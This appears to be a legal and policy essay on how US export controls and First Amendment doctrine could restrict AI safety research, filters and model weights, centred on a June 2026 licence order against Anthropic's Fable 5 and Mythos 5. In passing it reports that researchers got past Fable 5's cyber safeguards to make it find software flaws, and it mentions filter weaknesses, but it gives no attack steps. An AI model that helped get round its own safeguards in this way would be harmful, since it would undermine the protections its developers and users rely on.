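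The rule would have controlled protective techniques only where they were inseparable from a powerful model. It covered any value that a model learned during training, so it would have controlled the effects of alignment training along with the rest of a large model's weights. The operations used in later training, including alignment training, also counted towards the threshold. The rule would not have covered a small misuse filter, which would have fallen far below that threshold, or an interpretability tool, which has no large model's weights of its own.

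The rule never took effect in practice. BIS announced that companies would have 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The administration said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. For the next year, the United States had no working export control aimed at AI models.

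### The June 2026 order

That changed on Friday 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, including misuse filters. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

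At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

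The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China. Just Security described the tool as familiar but its breadth in this case as unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he feared those agencies would use the models.

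A report from Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), written on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. According to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), one security researcher who had seen the Amazon work called it defensive research and denied that it was a jailbreak.

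Officials described the events differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had first raised the matter with the White House. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said no such review was necessary. The public record does not show which side described the risk more accurately, partly because the government has not published its evaluation.

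On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement. Fable 5 remained switched off. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a better filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and government researchers tested it. The new filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems.

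Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

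This was the first known export control on a particular advanced AI model. Unlike the encryption rules, it restricted a capable model, and officials imposed it because they doubted the model's protection. They did not try to stop Anthropic from exporting its filters or publishing how they worked. Anthropic got the model back on sale after strengthening its protection, unlike a software company in the 1990s that got permission to export its product by weakening the protection.

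The order could still have hindered safety research as a side effect. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use either model, even to study its safeguards, and outside researchers could not test Fable 5 until it came back. The order might also discourage people from looking for weaknesses, since one report led to a worldwide shutdown within days. Anthropic responded to the second problem by asking other companies to help it write a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would account for how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find.

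### Whether using a model is an export

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the export-control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The government had again changed course before a court could decide whether it had the power it was using.

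Legion had a good argument. Someone who uses a hosted model sends questions and gets answers, but never receives the weights or the code. BIS had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software was not an export if the customers received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown pointed out that those opinions were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, still pending at the end of June, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

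The government's best reply is probably that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without seeing its weights. They do this by asking the model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answered that engineers can also recover source code from object code, with effort, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. This answer is fair for foreigners inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code to another country is an export. For users abroad, Legion's stronger argument is that the model stays on its server.

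The essay also suggested that Anthropic might escape the EAR because its software was so widely available. That looks doubtful, because the relevant exclusion covers things that people can obtain and pass on freely, and Anthropic's customers could do neither with Fable 5. Releasing the weights would have brought the model within the exclusion, but would have made the government's security problem much worse.

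The letter's stated grounds also had weaknesses. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Britons too. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the statute's procedure for identifying emerging technology, which calls for consultation between agencies and public notice. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities. Kessler answered only part of this in testimony a month later, confirming that the department had skipped the interagency review.

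These questions matter here because many protective techniques are online services. A company can screen its chatbot's messages by sending them to another company's filter, without receiving the filter's code. On BIS's older view, a foreign customer who did this would not be receiving an export. The view behind the June order might treat the same use as an export, and BIS could then stop the service with a letter.

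### China's draft list

China's draft rules take almost the opposite approach. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers placing a restricted model on computers overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. A Chinese company could therefore let Canadians use its best model from servers in China, which the June order stopped Anthropic from doing from servers in the United States.

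The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and simplify licensing for exporters of open-source technology. Most other AI technology would remain free to export. Public comment closed on 15 November, but since October exporters have had to register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules.

The ministry said one of its reasons was to prevent misuse, and its example was an offensive technique, a system that can write and alter malicious software by itself. The Reuters report mentions no safety or defensive technique among the 23, though a broad entry on models or agents could cover protective methods built into them. Either way, the controls would not apply to a Chinese researcher who publishes a safety paper. If both countries keep their exemptions for published work, researchers can continue to share safety research across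 the border in papers and open code even while their governments restrict the models.

### Export control as leverage

Some American officials have begun to describe export controls as a way to make AI companies cooperate. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in President Trump's 2 June executive order. Under that process, developers can show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

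Michael was blunter in October. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said yes and cited the old limits on exporting encryption as a precedent (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He was speaking as a vice chair of a new White House task force, where he was responsible for the government's relations with the companies.

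The encryption controls also gave officials this kind of leverage, but officials could point to a list that applied to everyone. An is-informed letter applies to one company, and the government doesn't have to publish it, so a company that has annoyed officials can't easily tell whether they are treating it like its competitors. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making major policy through private letters for a similar reason.

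Anthropic had grounds to worry about this. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how its models would be used. The Pentagon also told companies that used those models that they could no longer do business with the department. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the label unlawful and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Her ruling did not concern export controls, but it suggests that a company could challenge a letter on similar grounds if it had evidence that officials were punishing it.

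Most proposals for change would replace private letters with a more regular process. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could put models of concern into a temporary category on its control list, with technical limits that every developer could read. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a fair and open process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for a new agency to review the security of advanced models, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. Kessler, however, told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

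A new agency could help protective research if it had milder options than a shutdown, such as giving a developer a week to repair a filter. It would also need to see safeguards in detail, so the rules on what it could keep secret would matter to every developer that submitted a safeguard. The Remote Access Security Act would do the most to widen export control, by letting BIS regulate remote access to anything already subject to the EAR, including safety tools that a company keeps private and offers online.

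## Whether the First Amendment would protect AI safety papers, code and weights

Suppose a team at an American university builds a filter that blocks requests for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The team wants to publish a paper, post the source code and the filter's trained weights, and let people anywhere run messages through a copy on the university's servers. A federal agency objects to all four. The First Amendment would give the team a very strong defence for the paper but a weak one for the online service. The team's case would also depend heavily on whether the agency tried to ban the release or required the team to apply for a licence.

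### Bans and licences

To ban the paper, the agency would ask a judge to order the team not to publish it. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) call such an order a classic prior restraint. Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To get one, the government generally has to meet Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case by proving that this particular publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, but later judges and scholars have treated his test as the standard.

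The agency could instead require everyone to get a licence before releasing a filter. The team would have to apply even if its filter was harmless, and the agency could delay the release without first proving anything to a judge. Courts accept licensing more readily than bans if the scheme has clear criteria and the *Freedman* safeguards, which the encryption rules lacked. Courts don't insist on all of these when a scheme applies regardless of what people want to say, as with permits for events in a park.

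A refusal can still be unlawful even if the licensing procedure is good. Film boards like the one in *Freedman* existed mainly to catch obscene films, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. An official who refused a licence for a scientific paper would still need a reason strong enough to justify banning it. Procedural safeguards help the government most when the material is only partly protected, as source code is and weights may be.

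| Form of the filter | Claim to protection | Main authority | What the government would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Very strong | The Pentagon Papers case | That publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Source code | Fairly strong | *Junger* and *Corley* | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a rule that restricts no more speech than it needs to |
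| Trained weights | Weak and unsettled | No settled ruling, only analogies | Perhaps nothing under the First Amendment; at most, a compelling interest and a narrow rule |
| Online access | Weak for the team, somewhat better for users | *Vartuli* against; cases on listeners and on tools for speech in favour | Probably an important interest, if a court sees any speech at all |

### The hydrogen bomb article

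The government has persuaded a judge that a technical article met Stewart's test. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to look into the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. Over six months he toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, interviewed people who worked there, and pieced together a design for a hydrogen bomb.

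On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the department his article and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule covered much of the article and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, remarking that he would think long and hard "before I gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda.

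He issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March and explained it in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country needs heavy industry and many skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he found that it contained vital ideas that were not public, and that these could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on approaches that don't work. He gave the example of a French team in the late 1930s that didn't fully allow for neutrons from one fission setting off further fissions. The oversight now looks elementary, but no physicist spotted it for about a year.

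Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that this could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that the government could suppress reports of troop movements in wartime, and Warren likened the article to such a report. He also pointed out that the Pentagon Papers dealt with past events, and that no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied to them.

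Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered to appoint five mediators. The magazine's lawyer answered that the editors would not compromise, and Warren said he had hoped to avoid what might become "a dangerous precedent", according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (*Press*, New Zealand, 1979).

Warren's reasoning doesn't fit Stewart's test very well, because Stewart asked what would surely happen and most of Warren's findings concern what the article could do. To meet the test, Warren counted speeding up another country's weapons programme as immediate damage in itself. He also relied on written statements from experts who disagreed with one another, and he heard no cross-examination. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, supported the government. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore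 laboratory, became the star witness for the other side. Warren was in effect multiplying a small chance by an enormous loss. That is a sensible way to make many decisions, but it lets the government restrain a publication on much weaker evidence than Stewart had in mind.

The injunction also made it hard to argue about the case in public. The magazine's lawyers got security clearances and then could not tell their clients what they heard in the closed hearings. Erwin Knoll, the editor, told Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979) that he could not discuss the article's contents or even confirm or deny what others had published.

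A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter also used public libraries to research articles on how the bomb worked. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two government weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. In a second ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge still refused to lift the injunction. He thought the newspaper articles were too vague to matter. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake and removed them as soon as they noticed, and he couldn't tell whether any foreign agent had read them.

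The secret came out through Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby. He described his own bomb design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers. The government got an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but gave up after the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in a bare order, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. By suing, the government had also revealed that Morland's design was broadly right.

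No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, and as one trial judge's opinion it doesn't bind other judges. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the case still provides precedent for decisions about classified information, but it is better evidence of how a frightened judge may behave than of what the law is.

### Whether a safety paper could do that kind of harm

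The paper on the misuse filter would be very hard to ban. A foreign developer who copied the method would do the United States little harm, so the government would have to show some other harm. It might argue that attackers could use the paper to get past the filter. Suppose the team admits that the filter often misses a request spread over five messages. An attacker would still need to find a chatbot that used the filter unchanged, get useful answers from it, grow the pathogen and release it. The developer could fix the weakness at any time before the attacker had the answers. A judge who required proof that publication would "surely" cause harm could not block the paper on that basis.

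An appendix might be less protected if it printed the team's training examples along with expert notes on which details were dangerous, because it could be publishing part of a recipe. The government could then ask a judge to remove only the appendix, much as it asked only for deletions in 1979. The Federation of American Scientists foresaw a similar problem in its brief to Warren, giving genetic engineering as an example of a field where researchers might one day discover means of destruction that nobody should publish.

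Warren's approach would give the government its best chance against a purely protective paper. A new way to detect deception in AI models might let a rival's army trust its systems, and deploy them, a year sooner. If speeding up a weapons programme counts as immediate damage, perhaps speeding up that deployment does too. But Warren was dealing with a weapon whose power nobody doubted. Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human existence. Warren also saw no good reason for the public to have the bomb's technical details. A deception detector, by contrast, could help engineers prevent accidents, so a judge would have to weigh that benefit against the harm.

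Research on attacks is less protected, because a working method for breaking a widely used cipher would come much closer to meeting Stewart's test. Criminals could apply it the same day. The government would still have to act before anyone else published the method, and the *Progressive* case suggests that this is difficult once reporters and hobbyists know there is something to find.

### A born-secret rule for AI research

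Mark and Scher consider a law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let agencies classify AI research done outside the government. They compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and the chips that run the algorithms to uranium and plutonium.

Supporters of secrecy have one good historical example of it working. In 1940 physicists, Leo Szilard among the first, began to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But Szilard and the others withheld their results voluntarily, and those results were a step towards a weapon.

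Classifying a professor's paper would not by itself stop her from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still had to ask a court to stop newspapers from publishing them. The government could instead prosecute her after publication, but a trial may force officials to confirm the secret or reveal more of it. For that reason, agencies often prefer to discipline leakers internally, but they can't do that to someone who doesn't work for them.

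A new statute would help the government in court, since Warren gave a lot of weight to having one, but it would not change the constitutional test. Mark and Scher conclude that restraints under such a law could survive only if the government had hard evidence of the danger in each case, which would limit the scheme to a few papers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, issued their work under another title, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), and described the analysis as a starting point in an area outside its team's expertise.

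A law of this kind could easily restrict protective research. The Atomic Energy Act has no exception for data on making atomic weapons safer. A similar law on the training of advanced AI models would cover alignment training as well as methods for making models more powerful. Congress could exempt safety research, but some techniques improve both safety and usefulness, and an official would have to decide whether each one was exempt. An official who is unsure will probably choose secrecy, as Admiral Inman did with the voice scrambler.

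### The filter's source code

The agency would have a better chance of winning in court if it restricted only the source code, not the paper. Appeals courts have held that source code can be speech, but they apply a more lenient test than Stewart's when the government regulates what the code does.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run AI models. People write these programs in languages such as Python, discuss them, and teach them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher expect a university project to have a stronger claim than a company's private code. It would also help the imagined filter's claim that its training code, like Bernstein's Snuffle, is incomplete and cannot block anything until somebody supplies examples and trains a model. Other researchers would mostly use the code to see how the method works.

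The law professor Orin Kerr objected to *Junger* with the example of a new padlock. Handing someone a sample to take apart may be the best way to explain the lock, but that doesn't make the lock speech. If an object counts as speech because it conveys information about itself, he argued, then so does everything else, including a kick in the shins. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, places most algorithms low on the scale because they are instructions. Courts have allowed governments to punish people for distributing instructions on tax evasion, drug manufacture and murder for hire.

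Even under the lenient test, the agency would have to name an important interest that the restriction served. For encryption code, that interest was foreign intelligence, and for a defence built into a drone's image classifier, it could be the survival of American tanks. It is hard to see what interest the agency could name for restricting a filter that stops people from growing pathogens.

### Whether weights are speech

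A very crude filter might use one weight, or score, for each word and block any request whose scores total more than 2. If "anthrax" scores 2.1, "grow" 0.6 and "vaccine" −0.8, the filter blocks a request to grow anthrax, which totals 2.7, but allows one about growing anthrax for a vaccine, which totals 1.9. Anyone can read those weights and disagree with them. A good modern filter may have billions of weights, and hardly any of them mean anything on their own.

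This is the main reason several scholars deny that weights are speech. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, an essay for the national security law site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2024) compares a few lines of a toy model's source code with a block of its weights. A programmer can quickly follow the code, but even an expert can't make sense of the numbers without running the model or analysing it with a computer. Rozenshtein concludes that weights are mainly instructions for machines. He allows some exceptions, such as when a person posts weights to protest against regulation, or when a ban might interfere with users' own right to use a model.

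He joined Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in applying the argument to a California safety bill that never became law. The bill would have made it hard to release the weights of a very capable model unless the developer could reasonably rule out disasters such as mass-casualty weapons. They argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that such a rule is constitutional because it targets what the weights do. Mark and Scher agree that weights are probably unprotected. So do Trevino and Nikolich (2026), whose conference presentation *Securing the Weights* treats sharing weights as conduct, not speech. They add that security researchers regard weights as valuable assets that people may steal or misuse, which is a stronger reason to guard a powerful model than to guard a filter.

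In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher gave no opinion on whether object code is protected, and the Second Circuit later treated some object code as speech in *Corley*. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and mistakenly take the *Bernstein* appeals panel to have ruled that object code is unprotected. Their comparison may still be right, but they rely too heavily on *Bernstein* to support it.

Paradis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He separates a language model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which he regards as data representing a huge collection of human speech. People choose what goes into that collection, and their choices affect the model's answers. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that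 presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis therefore thinks that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the weights, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. This is his weakest point, as he partly concedes, because a disc plays back what somebody recorded, while a language model can produce endless text that no one wrote or chose. His point about editorial choice is harder to dismiss, and it applies well to a misuse filter. The university team decided which requests were too dangerous to answer, labelled thousands of examples accordingly, and stored that judgement in the weights, which resembles the content moderation in *NetChoice*. But the filter's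 output is only a score, and people who download the filter will mostly want it to block things, so a court could easily treat it as a tool.

Posting the weights for other researchers to test would strengthen the team's case a little. Those researchers would need the weights to look for requests that the filter misses or to study how it distinguishes vaccine questions from weapons questions. Rozenshtein argues, however, that people use weights mainly to run models, even if scientists sometimes study them as data. That is true of most models on the internet, but it would be less true of an experimental filter that only a few laboratories had downloaded.

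If the courts side with Rozenshtein, the agency would need legal authority to restrict the weights but hardly any First Amendment justification. If they side with Paradis, the restriction would face strict scrutiny, which restrictions sometimes survive in national security cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching organisations on the terrorist list how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this ruling would help a government trying to restrict dangerous models. It would help less against the filter team, because *Holder* concerned training for particular banned groups, and the team would be posting its weights for everyone.

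### The filter as an online service

People who use the filter online send it a message and get back a verdict, such as "block". The team could describe each verdict as its own opinion about the message. But a chatbot that automatically follows the verdict acts much like the currency traders in *Vartuli*, where the court found no protected speech.

A service that returned full written answers would have a better claim to protection. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that what AI systems write is speech, not conduct, and that recognising this is better than letting the government decide what they may write. Salib disagrees, arguing in a law review article that AI outputs are not protected speech because no human being is communicating through them. Salib says they still get some protection, because the First Amendment also limits what the government can do to listeners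 and to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. Mark and Scher would protect text that a person uses an AI model to produce, but not the model as a speaker in its own right.

None of this helps the filter team much. Its customers could argue that they need the filter to run a chatbot, and that their chatbot is a tool for speech. Even if a court accepted this, it would probably require the agency to show only that its rule served an important interest and was reasonably careful. The team would have a much stronger case if it could show that officials had cut off the service to punish the team for criticising them, because retaliation violates the First Amendment even when the government could have restricted the service for a legitimate reason.

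### Licensing while the question is open

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it was still unclear in October 2026 whether weights are speech. He recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway, such as prompt decisions on applications and stated reasons for them. These protections would give the system a better chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and the government would lose little by including them if courts decide otherwise.

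Under such a system, the agency might publish its criteria, for example that a filter's weights must not let users recover dangerous training examples. It would then have 30 days to decide on the filter team's request, and if it missed the deadline, the team could post the weights. If the agency refused, it would have to go to court quickly and prove its case. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came without published criteria and did not require the government to defend it in court.

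Mark and Scher expect licensing of powerful models to survive a First Amendment challenge if it includes safeguards of this kind. But they warn that AI develops quickly and agencies make rules slowly, so the criteria could be out of date before they took effect. Rules about testing what a model writes may also face strict scrutiny, because a test for bioweapons instructions, for instance, depends on the content of the answers. A law requiring developers to use misuse filters could therefore be harder to defend than Paradis's critics suggest, even though it would spread protective techniques instead of restricting them.
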